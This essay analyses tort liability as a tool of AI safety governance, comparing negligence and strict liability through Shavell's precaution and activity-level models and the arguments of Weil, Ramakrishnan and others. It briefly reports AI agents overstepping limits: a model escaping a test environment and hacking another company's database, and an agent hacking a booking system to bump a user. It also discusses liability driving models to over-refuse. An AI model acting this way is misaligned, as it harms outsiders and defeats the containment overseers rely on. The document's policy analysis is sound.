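# Liability as an incentive for AI safety: how it works, how it scales with observed harm, and where it falls short of safety rules

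## What liability is, and the case for relying on it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. If one person wrongfully injures another or damages their property, the victim can sue, and a court can order the wrongdoer to pay. Lawyers call such a wrong a tort, and the duty to pay for it tort liability. Tort law covers nearly every lawsuit between private parties that isn't about a broken contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, listed some examples in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*: car crashes, a punch in the face, a keyed car, medical malpractice, and defective products. Judges made most American tort law, one decision at a time, and each state has its own version, which its legislature can change.

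Companies that build artificial intelligence owe this duty like everyone else. Some legal scholars, including Weil, think liability could be the main way to keep AI safe. A company that expects to pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to prevent it, and no official needs to tell it how. These scholars are mainly concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others). Other scholars object that lawsuits come too late, cost companies too little, or even give them reasons to avoid learning what their models can do.

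### From accident to payment

Suppose a driver reading a text message runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The cyclist breaks a leg, owes a hospital $30,000 and loses $10,000 in wages. He asks the driver's insurer for the money, and if the insurer refuses, he sues the driver, which makes him the plaintiff and the driver the defendant. To win, he has to show that each of four things is more likely true than not.

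First, he must show a duty, meaning that the driver owed him some care. This is easy on the road. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everybody owes a general duty, to strangers as well as customers, to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. The duty applies much less consistently where the loss is purely financial or emotional. Second, he must show breach, the driver's failure to take that care, and phone records may prove this. Third, he must show causation, a link from the breach to the broken leg. If he had swerved in front of the car so late that an attentive driver would have hit him too, the texting made no difference and the claim fails. Finally, he must show damage, an actual loss. If the car had missed him, he would have had little or nothing to sue for.

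A judge decides questions of law, such as whether a duty existed. A jury decides questions of fact, such as whether the driver breached the duty and how large the loss is. Bills and wages are simple to add up, but pain is harder to value. Weil told AXRP that most such calculations are "pretty black box", with experts testifying and the jury coming up with a number. The judge can overturn that number only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Suppose this jury would value the pain at $20,000, for a total loss of $60,000.

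The vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and those that don't can take several years or even decades. Settlements still depend on what a court would be likely to award. If the lawyers on both sides give the cyclist a four-in-five chance of winning $60,000, his claim is worth about $48,000 before legal costs, and both sides save money by settling near that figure. The driver's insurer will usually pay, because nearly every state requires drivers to carry insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) observes that firms in many industries buy insurance largely because liability rules would otherwise leave them to pay for other people's injuries themselves.

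### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

The cyclist's claim is for negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, given the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of guarding against it. They also rely on outside standards, so a driver who broke a traffic law or a manufacturer that ignored its industry's safety practices will have trouble persuading a jury that they were careful. If the driver had hit the cyclist while sober, alert and within the speed limit, the cyclist would have to bear his own loss.

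Strict liability removes that defence, so the defendant pays for the harm he caused however careful he was. A man who keeps a tiger behind a double fence still pays if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, and much the same applies to a firm that stores explosives in a town. Courts reserve this rule for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. They consider the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, the activity's social value and how common it is. They rarely add to the list. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil proposes adding frontier AI development.

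Products liability is the branch of tort law that holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products. The textbook example is a soda bottle that bursts in someone's hand. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 California case about such a bottle, Justice Roger Traynor pointed out that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process well enough to say what went wrong. Partly for that reason, courts came to excuse plaintiffs from proving carelessness in many product cases. Some products liability rules are now strict while others closely resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state.

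The law is partly unsettled on which of these covers AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who co-wrote the 2024 article, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. He adds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. So when Weil and others speak of making developers strictly liable, they are mostly proposing a change in the law.

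Damages can be compensatory or punitive. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss, and the cyclist's $60,000 is all of this kind. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant or deter others. If the driver had been drunk and racing a friend through a school zone, a jury might add $150,000, even though the cyclist's injury would be the same. Courts generally allow punitive damages only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how large they can be relative to the compensation.

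### Harm to outsiders, and ways to correct for it

The economic argument for liability starts with externalities, which are the harms or benefits of an activity to people other than those engaged in it. A developer trains a model and a customer pays to use it, and both expect to gain. If the model injures a third party, the price the customer paid does not reflect that harm.

In a hypothetical example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a powerful model ask it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines worldwide, whose owners had no dealings with the developer. Ramakrishnan cites a similar incident that later took place in July 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database.

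Suppose, using invented numbers for the worm example, that a properly isolated test environment would cost the developer $2 million and would spare outsiders, on average, $20 million of damage. The isolation is a precaution, meaning anything a developer spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe, including revenue lost by waiting. Counting everyone's interests, it is well worth the cost. But a developer that will never have to pay for the damaged machines saves $2 million by going without it, and may do so without malice or ignorance, because other people bear the $20 million loss.

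One remedy is a prescriptive rule, which is set before any harm occurs and legally requires or forbids specified actions. A regulator might order developers to test hacking abilities only on machines with no outside connection, send inspectors, and fine those who disobey, whether or not a worm ever gets out. A developer that obeys has met its obligation under the rule, even if it knows of a better precaution that the regulator has not thought of. Approval systems, such as the Food and Drug Administration's for prescription drugs, go further and keep a product off the market until officials accept it as safe enough.

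Under a liability rule, the developer decides how to handle the risk. It can isolate its machines, run the test on a weaker model, or skip the test, but it has to pay if a worm escapes and does damage. A regulator must work out in advance which precautions are worth requiring, whereas a court rules on one injury that has already happened. Under strict liability, the court does not have to consider precautions at all.

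*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that lawsuits suit AI better than a tax, which is economists' usual answer to pollution. Taxing carbon dioxide makes sense because economists can estimate roughly how much climate damage another ton adds, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil expects the reverse with AI. Nobody can say precisely how much risk a given decision in an AI laboratory adds, so regulators would have no measure on which to base a tax, but when injuries occur, they should often be traceable to a particular system and the people behind it.

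### Weil's thesis

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, favoured federal action against a patchwork of state laws. He warned in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that relying heavily on tort law might be premature. Eight days later, Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability should be the backbone of AI governance and that it has three advantages over the alternatives.

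He first claims that liability works even when people disagree wildly about how dangerous AI is. Some researchers expect catastrophe soon, and others think the fear is overblown. A legislature that writes prescriptive rules has to take a position on this in advance, because strict rules impose large costs from the first day, and if it guesses wrong the rules will be too lax or too harsh. Liability doesn't require anyone to settle the question first because, he writes, it "scales automatically with risk, as revealed in cases where individual plaintiffs suffer real injuries." Developers will pay little if AI turns out to be safe and causes few injuries, and a great deal if it turns out to be dangerous, so sceptics and alarmed researchers can both accept the arrangement without persuading each other. However, payments rise only with revealed risk, the part of the danger that has already caused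 actual injuries or losses.

Weil also claims that strict liability can induce the optimal level of precaution, whereas a standard of reasonable care would induce only the customary level. In his example, an SUV runs over a pedestrian, and the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether a lighter car would have done as well. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques (methods for getting a model to do what its makers intend), but not whether anyone should have built such a system given the present state of knowledge. A strictly liable company has to consider that question itself because it pays for the harm either way. This reasoning follows a standard economic model of accidents, in which the company should keep adding precautions as long as each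 one saves more in harm than it costs. However, according to Ramakrishnan, strict liability does not clearly apply to developers now.

Weil also argues that liability protects people whom the market does not. A user harmed by a chatbot can switch to a competitor, and the fear of losing customers gives the company some reason to be careful. But the owner of a machine that the worm destroyed is not a customer. Liability gives that owner a claim against the developer, so the developer has a reason to count the owner's losses among its own costs. Weil thinks developers are also best placed to find the remedy, which might be a different system architecture, more research into how models work internally, or longer testing before release. The incentive also continues after a regulator has approved the product.

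### Who disagrees, and about what

Hardly anyone in this debate wants liability alone or rules alone; people disagree about which to rely on more. In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts a role for prescriptive rules as long as they do not displace the right to sue. Weil also grants that tort law cannot handle some harms, such as political disinformation.

Frazier objects in AI Frontiers that social norms about AI are still forming, that judges without technical training could shape the technology in unintended ways, and that smaller firms would struggle with dozens of differing state laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues welcome liability as a stopgap and a supplement, but they would probably choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one, because plaintiffs may be unable to trace an injury to a model and because no company can pay for a harm larger than its own resources. Ramakrishnan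 (2026) defends negligence against the stricter rules that Weil prefers, partly because strict liability may suppress uses of AI that benefit the public, and argues more strongly for regulation than van der Merwe and colleagues did in 2024. He argues that any exposure to lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, expect insurers to set developers' premiums by company size and industry, as they did for cyberattacks, so that a safer developer would save little. A companion piece, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), favours compulsory reporting of risks and incidents. Geistfeld, a tort scholar, contends in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*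 (2026) that the mainstream argument for strict liability is biased because it does not properly account for insurance.

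## How liability is meant to produce the right precautions

Weil's claim that strict liability leads to the optimal level of precaution rests on a short piece of mathematics whose central result the economist John Prather Brown proved in 1973. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) extended it to cover how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. The notation in Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), is the simplest to follow.

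### The total that society wants to minimise

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on precaution. An accident would do h dollars of harm, and it happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The expected harm is p(x)h, the average loss if the same situation were repeated many times. Society's total expected loss is the spending on precaution plus the expected harm, or x + p(x)h. The best level of precaution is the x that minimizes this total. Shavell assumes diminishing returns, meaning each further dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it. The developer should then keep spending until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

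In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% with no precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. He uses the example to make a point about a developer with only $5 billion in assets, but suppose for now that the developer could pay any judgment in full.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total |
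|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $0.4 billion |

The comprehensive regime has the lowest total of precaution costs and expected harm. The first $10 million spent removes $2 billion of expected harm, the next $40 million removes $1 billion, and the last $150 million removes $800 million. Returns diminish, but even the last step removes much more expected harm than it costs.

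A hypothetical fourth regime, which is not in Ramakrishnan's footnote, would cost $350 million and leave a risk of 0.05%. It would remove another $100 million of expected harm at an extra cost of $150 million, raising the total back to $450 million. By this reckoning, society should stop at the comprehensive regime and accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The calculation treats that chance as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $200 million, because Shavell assumes that everyone is risk-neutral and cares only about averages. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than its dollar value can use a larger h, which raises the best level of precaution.

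### The developer's own bill under each rule

A developer always pays for its own precautions. Under strict liability it also pays h whenever the accident happens, which adds p(x)h to its expected costs. Its total expected cost is therefore x + p(x)h, the same total that society wants to minimise, and the developer chooses the comprehensive regime to save money. If its engineers find a way to reduce the risk to 0.1% for $100 million, its expected cost drops to $300 million, so it has a financial reason to use the new method.

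Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the court decides that reasonable care means the comprehensive regime. A developer that adopts it spends $200 million and owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. A developer that stops at the advanced regime spends only $50 million but faces another $1 billion in expected damages. So the developer chooses the comprehensive regime, as it does under strict liability. Brown found that both rules lead to the right precautions. They differ in who bears the remaining $200 million of expected harm, which falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

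The negligence result depends on the court picking the right regime. If the court accepts the basic regime as reasonable, the developer will spend $10 million, leave a 1% risk and owe nothing, and the total cost to society will be $2.01 billion instead of $0.4 billion. Weil expects courts to err in this direction because he thinks they will settle for well-established techniques.

Courts can also require too much precaution. If the court insisted on the $350 million regime, the developer would comply, because that would cost less than the $400 million it would expect to pay if it adopted the comprehensive regime and was found negligent. Society would then be paying for precautions that aren't worth their cost. If the required regime cost $500 million, the developer would ignore the standard, adopt the comprehensive regime and pay any damages, just as under strict liability. Shavell derives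 both outcomes in general form. He adds that developers who can't predict the court's standard will tend to take more care than it requires, because some extra care is a cheap way to avoid being mistakenly found negligent.

The likelihood of these errors depends on what a court has to know. Under strict liability, it needs to know only the size of the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine what the developer did and what it should have done. The second question requires something like the whole table above, including the risks that other regimes would have left, and nobody can fill in such a table for a frontier model with much confidence. Weil therefore thinks that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, despite its reputation for harshness. It isn't necessarily cheaper overall, because it gives every victim a claim and so leads to more lawsuits. Each negligence lawsuit costs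 more to fight, however, and Shavell sees no general reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

Courts leave some precautions out of the negligence standard because they can't observe them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no witness can report. An AI company's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read test results. A strictly liable company still has a reason to get these precautions right, since it pays for the accidents it causes. Shavell similarly argues that if courts don't consider how much a firm spends on inventing safer technology, a firm that only has to avoid negligence will spend too little on it.

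This matters a good deal for AI because, as Weil points out, nobody yet knows how to build highly capable systems that reliably behave safely, so the most valuable precautions may be ones that nobody has invented. A court can hardly blame a company for leaving out a technique that wasn't yet known.

### How much of the activity, as well as how carefully

Besides deciding how careful to be, the developer decides how many models to release, how capable to make them and how widely to sell them. Economists call these other decisions the activity level, which was the main subject of Shavell's 1980 article.

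His example is a driver who goes out on a whim. However carefully she drives, every mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under negligence, she owes nothing to pedestrians she injures while driving carefully, so she goes whenever the trip is worth more to her than the petrol and the effort of driving well. Under strict liability, she also has to count the damages she expects to pay injured pedestrians, and she skips trips that are worth less to her than the total.

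If b(z) is the benefit of doing the activity z times, the best outcome for society maximises b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). A strictly liable driver maximises the same quantity. A driver who takes due care under negligence maximises b(z) − zx, which omits the expected harm, so she drives too often. For businesses, the effect works through prices. Taxi fares under negligence leave out pedestrians' losses, so rides are too cheap and people take too many.

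Suppose a developer is considering one more release. The comprehensive regime would cost $200 million and leave $200 million of expected harm, as before. The release would earn $300 million before safety costs, which we assume for now is its whole benefit. Society would lose $100 million, because precautions and expected harm total $400 million. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the precautions, so it expects to make $100 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it also pays for the harm, so it expects to lose $100 million and holds back.

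Shavell thinks courts mostly leave the activity level out of their standard of reasonable care because they would be bad at judging it. A judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. Courts can partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which makes the activity more expensive and so discourages some of it.

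Weil applies this reasoning to AI when he predicts that courts won't ask whether anyone should have built a given model. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, he treats this as a limit of negligence law itself. He says that if current science can neither predict nor prevent some dangerous behaviour, a court can't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so the victim loses.

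Ramakrishnan calls this inaccurate. Releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can count as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. Courts have in any case condemned whole activities as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that flew out of the ground and hit a woman, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". (The club won, because the judges thought the risk was very small.)

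Ramakrishnan grants that judges sometimes throw out such claims, often because ordinary social norms permit the activity. People accept that a driver may take the prettier route, but he doubts they accept the release of a model that might do serious harm in ways its maker can't foresee. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and the instructions don't mention any difference between care and activity. He also expects that a developer who told a jury nothing could have prevented the harm would risk punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence in a case about a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers in those cases had all said they took reasonable precautions.

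These cases seem to show that a court can find a release negligent in itself, so Weil's claim is too strong as he states it. But they are rather extreme. A drug that is too harmful for anyone to take is easier to condemn than a model that helps most of its users and injures a few outsiders. Shavell expected courts to judge an activity level when the right level was easy to see, but doubted that they could judge matters of degree. Much of what a developer decides is a matter of degree, such as whether to launch this spring or next, or to ten million users or a hundred million. Strict liability affects these choices far more than negligence does.

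Strict liability creates a different activity problem, because it gives victims too little reason to limit their own exposure to risk. If pedestrians always get full compensation, they also have less reason to look before crossing. The law can deal with this carelessness by denying compensation to careless victims, a defence called contributory negligence, but careful pedestrians will still walk along dangerous roads more often than they should. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the victim's losses and on how careful each side was can give both sides the right activity level, because each would have to bear the entire loss and they can't both do that.

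So the choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to control. Shavell thinks this helps explain why the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable. The keeper is doing something unusual and dangerous, while his neighbours are going about their daily lives. A stranger whose computer is wrecked by an escaped worm is in the neighbours' position, since there is no reason to want him to own fewer computers. The argument for strict liability is weaker when a chatbot harms its own users, because they decide how often to rely on it. They are more like the man in another of Shavell's examples, who buys a power mower and then chooses how often to mow.

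### Benefits that the developer does not capture

The extra release above was a bad idea because its total benefit was only $300 million. Suppose it also brings $250 million of gains that the developer can't charge for. Patients might get earlier diagnoses that are worth far more to them than the subscription price, or outside researchers might learn something from the model. Society would then come out $150 million ahead. A strictly liable developer would still cancel the release, because it expects to earn $300 million and spend $400 million, but under negligence the developer would go ahead.

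Ramakrishnan argues forcefully for the main objection to strict liability, which is that it makes a company bear all the costs of an activity even when the company keeps only part of the benefits. He thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose technologies, which tend to benefit many people who never pay for them. He counts frontier models among these technologies, along with computers and the internet.

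One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal from it. Under a fully general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim the stolen money just because its model taught well. Another is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If its developer has to pay whenever a user misuses an answer to harm himself, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for users as a whole. Developers might also avoid the consumer market, where some users are in poor mental health, and sell to businesses instead.

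An old argument holds that a business that can't pay for the damage it does should close, and an English court said much the same of dangerous machines in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan replies that markets don't work so neatly, and that liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines off the market or held back their production. He adds that the liability rule affects many smaller decisions about what a model will and won't do, as well as whether to release it.

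A better answer is to pay developers for the benefits and still charge them for the harm. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that strict liability combined with subsidies is in principle the right response to activities that benefit outsiders. In the example, a $250 million grant tied to the release would turn the developer's expected loss of $100 million into a gain of $150 million, so it would go ahead. A release with no outside benefits would get no grant and stay cancelled. Negligence can't distinguish between these releases, because it spares a careful developer liability for the same $200 million of expected harm however large or small the outside benefits are.

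Weil describes excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause as a poorly targeted subsidy. Congress already spends billions on grants, tax credits and prizes for innovation, and he would use those tools instead. He also thinks the conflict between safety and benefits is often slight. If a developer can cut the risk without giving up much of what makes the model useful, liability mostly pushes it to do so.

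Ramakrishnan replies that no realistic subsidy would be fine-grained enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering the earlier questions about medicines earns the developer $1 million a year, is worth another $20 million to users, and leads to $5 million of harm through misuse. Society gains $16 million if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $4 million, so it makes the model refuse. A subsidy of $100 million a year for medical AI in general wouldn't change that decision, because the developer would keep the full $100 million if the model refuses and $96 million if it answers.

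Only a payment for answering this kind of question would change the decision, and the government would have to offer a similar payment for every other useful but risky thing a model can do. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create such a scheme, or that officials could run it well. He says a court choosing a liability rule today should assume the scheme doesn't exist.

This reply is strong when the benefit and the harm come from the same act, as when a model answers a question. It is weaker when a precaution removes harm without reducing any public benefit, as with an isolated test environment. To avoid discouraging good answers, the negligence alternative also requires courts to judge whether answering a particular question for a particular user was justified, which isn't obviously easier than setting a subsidy. Ramakrishnan admits that courts may strike the wrong balance and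 that even negligence suits may deter useful releases. He thinks judges can limit the damage by dismissing weak categories of claim early, as they already do elsewhere.

The two sides come closer on narrower rules. One such rule could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would spare the programming tutor. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. If carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help is abnormally dangerous, courts would still have to decide whether finding weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, is too. Finding weaknesses also helps defenders repair them, and that benefit may sometimes outweigh the harm.

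He is much more sympathetic to a form of strict liability for flagrant malfunctions, such as a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself. Such a malfunction is good evidence that the developer was careless, so holding the developer liable would seldom punish a justified release. But he thinks negligence law could achieve most of the same effect by letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction.

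### What has to be true for the result to hold

A strictly liable developer chooses the right precautions only if the amount it expects to pay equals the expected harm. For the two to be equal, every victim must trace the harm to the developer and sue, the developer must pay for the harm in full, and it must estimate the risk correctly.

The developer may still take the right precautions if its expected liability differs slightly from the harm. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime costs $150 million and removes $800 million of expected harm, so the developer will do it if it expects to pay more than about 19 cents for each dollar of harm. If it expects to pay between 4 and 19 cents, it will choose the advanced regime, and below 4 cents it will choose the basic one. These thresholds would change with different costs and harms.

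When the harm is very large, full payment is the first condition to fail. Ramakrishnan's developer, for example, had only $5 billion to cover $200 billion in harm. When the harm is very small, a victim has no reason to sue if the lawsuit would cost more than he lost. Shavell gives an example in which an accident is certain without care and does $100 of harm. Spending $1 on care would cut its probability to 1%, but suing would cost the victim $200. He won't sue, so the injurer doesn't take care, and society loses $100 each time. If victims could commit themselves to suing, the injurer would take care and the expected total cost would be $4, including the expected cost of a lawsuit. An AI system that costs a great many people a small sum each could fit this pattern, unless they can share the cost by suing as a group. Other victims will want to sue but be unable to prove what caused their loss.

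The developer also has to know its own risks, because it chooses precautions based on what it believes p(x) and h to be. If it thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size, it will pick the advanced regime and leave a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, even though it would have to pay for all the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about developers who press on regardless of their legal exposure. Weil takes the worry seriously and suggests compulsory insurance, so that a more cautious party also judges the risk. He also wants legislatures to settle the liability rules early, since companies base their decisions on the liability they expect.

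These shortfalls multiply. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm will still choose the comprehensive regime, and so will one that thinks the risk is a third of its actual size. If both are true of a developer, it will act as though it had to pay only about 17 cents for each dollar of harm, and it will stop at the advanced regime.

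## How liability rises with the harm that occurs

Weil's claim that liability adjusts to the danger depends on a chain of events. People get hurt, some of them bring claims, and the developer settles or pays damages. The developer then raises its estimate of what it will owe in future, and either takes more precautions or deploys less. The adjustment fails if any step fails, and several steps are slow or unreliable.

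### From an injury to a safer product

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to handle companies' payments. In its first year the agent sends money to the wrong accounts, and 200 small suppliers lose $50,000 each, or $10 million in all. Half either never learn what went wrong or decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. The other 100 settle for an average of $40,000, so the developer pays $4 million.

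The developer had expected to pay $1 million. It plans to double its sales next year, and at the same error rate it would owe $8 million instead of the $2 million in its budget. Having a person approve each payment would cost $3 million a year and prevent three-quarters of the losses. This would save $1.5 million on the old estimate but $6 million on the new one, so the developer hires the staff. Without such a remedy, it might have cancelled the expansion.

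The developer bore only 40 cents of each dollar of harm in this example, and for small losses the share can be close to zero. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. Hardly anyone would sue over a missed class, although the same behaviour could do serious damage elsewhere.

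The developer has lost the $4 million whatever it does next, so the payment affects its decisions only by making future payments look larger. The claim that liability scales with risk can therefore mean either that damages rise with the harm that has already happened or that incentives rise with the harm the developer expects. A developer that fears ruinous lawsuits may be so careful that it never pays anything, and Weil told AXRP that liability could in principle work without companies "ever actually forking over any money". A developer that expects no trouble may take few precautions until its first large judgment. Low damages are therefore hard to interpret, because the technology may be safe, the developers may be frightened into taking care, or the victims may be unable to sue.

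Under negligence, developers pay only for the harm that plaintiffs can blame on carelessness. If injuries doubled because models had become less predictable, but every developer took the precautions that courts expect, the payments might not rise. The claim that liability rises with harm is therefore strongest for strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

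### A rule that a sceptic and a pessimist can both accept

Suppose a sceptic expects a developer's models to cause one serious incident a decade, and a pessimist expects two a year. Each incident would do $50 million of harm. Under a law imposing strict liability with full compensation, the sceptic expects the developer to pay an average of $5 million a year, and the pessimist expects it to pay $100 million. Both can still vote for the law, because the developer's payments will depend on how many incidents actually happen.

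Suppose the legislature instead considers a safety rule that requires a precaution costing $30 million a year and preventing half the incidents. The pessimist thinks it would prevent $50 million of harm a year and votes for it. The sceptic thinks it would prevent $2.5 million and votes against it. Both views are reasonable, and the legislature can't wait ten years to find out who is right. This is the strongest case for Weil's argument, which seems correct within its limits.

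However, the sceptic and the pessimist have agreed only about who pays. The developer still decides whether to take the precaution, based on its own estimate of the danger. If it shares the sceptic's view, it won't spend the $30 million, and if the pessimist is right, outsiders will suffer $50 million a year of harm that the precaution would have prevented. A pessimist who expects developers to be sceptics therefore has good reason to want the safety rule as well.

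The sceptic's figure of $5 million is also based on his assumptions that juries won't blame AI for harm it didn't cause and that the developer won't spend much on fighting weak claims. If he doubts either one, the liability rule may look as costly to him as the safety rule.

### What a developer can learn from a bad year

A developer that starts out too optimistic may change its mind after a few incidents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives an idea of how quickly this should happen.

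Suppose the developer is unsure of the yearly rate of serious incidents and represents its uncertainty with a Gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for rates because it is easy to update. Starting with Gamma(1, 2) is roughly equivalent to having seen one incident in two years. The developer's average estimate is then 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 incidents a year, and at $50 million per incident, its expected liability is $25 million a year.

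If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the belief after t more years with k incidents becomes Gamma(1 + k, 2 + t), and the average estimate is (1 + k)/(2 + t) incidents per year. Three incidents in the first year raise the estimate to 4/3, or about $67 million of expected liability, while a first year with none lowers it to 1/3, or about $17 million.

The same year affects developers differently depending on their starting beliefs. A sceptic might start with Gamma(1, 10), as if he had seen one incident in ten years, and a pessimist with Gamma(2, 1), as if he had seen two incidents in one year.

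| Starting belief | Expected liability at the start | After a year with no incidents | After a year with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, Gamma(1, 2) | $25 million | $17 million | $67 million |
| Sceptical, Gamma(1, 10) | $5 million | $4.5 million | $18 million |
| Pessimistic, Gamma(2, 1) | $100 million | $50 million | $125 million |

The $30 million precaution halves the number of incidents, so a developer will buy it once its expected liability exceeds $60 million. The uncertain developer buys it after one bad year, but the sceptical developer does not, even though it has just had three incidents in a year after expecting only one per decade.

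If the true rate is two incidents a year and exactly two occur every year, the uncertain developer will buy the precaution after two years. The sceptical one will take fourteen years, by which time it will have paid $1.4 billion for 28 incidents. A real company would probably abandon its starting estimate much sooner, or its shareholders would replace the people who made it. But how quickly a developer adjusts depends on how sure it was at the outset, which the law doesn't determine. A regulator could learn from the same incidents using the same formula, but under liability the developer loses money if it doesn't learn.

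### Slow courts and fast models

The formula assumed a steady rate of incidents, but developers replace their models within months. Three incidents with last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's, which may have better safeguards or more ability to do damage. The developer also has to learn how much of each loss a court will make it pay. It can count incidents as they happen, but it has to wait for court rulings to learn its share of the losses.

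Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that cases can take years or decades. Ramakrishnan reports that courts began to hear the first major batch of tort suits about general-purpose models only in the last few years. *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the suits he lists, dates from August 2025, and *Shamblin v. OpenAI* dates from November 2025.

Suppose a court takes four years to rule on harm caused by a developer's flagship model, and the developer releases a new flagship every six months. By the time of the ruling, the developer will have released eight newer models. If use of its models doubles every year, use will be sixteen times as high by then, and the developer will have expanded that much without knowing how much a court would make it pay.

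Delay also reduces what a judgment costs the developer. If the company can earn 20% a year on its money, a $50 million judgment due in four years costs it only about $24 million today, or 48 cents per dollar, unless the court adds interest. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, the developer chose the best safety regime as long as it expected to pay more than about 19 cents for each dollar of harm, so the delay alone would not change its choice. But if the developer bore only 40 cents of each dollar to begin with, as with the misdirected payments, the delay would reduce that to about 19 cents, which is roughly the threshold.

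These figures overstate the problem for a developer that already expects to pay, because it can change its plans as soon as it sees the incident, without waiting for the verdict. If a legislature set the liability rule in advance, developers wouldn't have to infer it from years of cases, though they still wouldn't know how much juries would award.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Estimates can be right on average and still lead to bad releases. Suppose five developers are each considering a similar release that would earn $80 million and do $100 million of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million, which average to the correct figure. The two developers with estimates below $80 million go ahead, and the other three hold back. With fifty developers, the lowest estimate would probably be even lower.

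Under liability, each developer compares its own profit with its own estimate of the damages, so the most optimistic estimate in the industry determines whether anyone releases this kind of model. The two that went ahead will pay for the harm later and may learn from it, but that doesn't help the people already hurt.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a version of this objection with Weil, who called it a fair critique of liability on its own. Weil gave the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doesn't believe that AI threatens human survival and so wouldn't worry much about being sued for endangering it. Weil wants compulsory insurance for this reason, though Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would examine developers closely enough to make it work.

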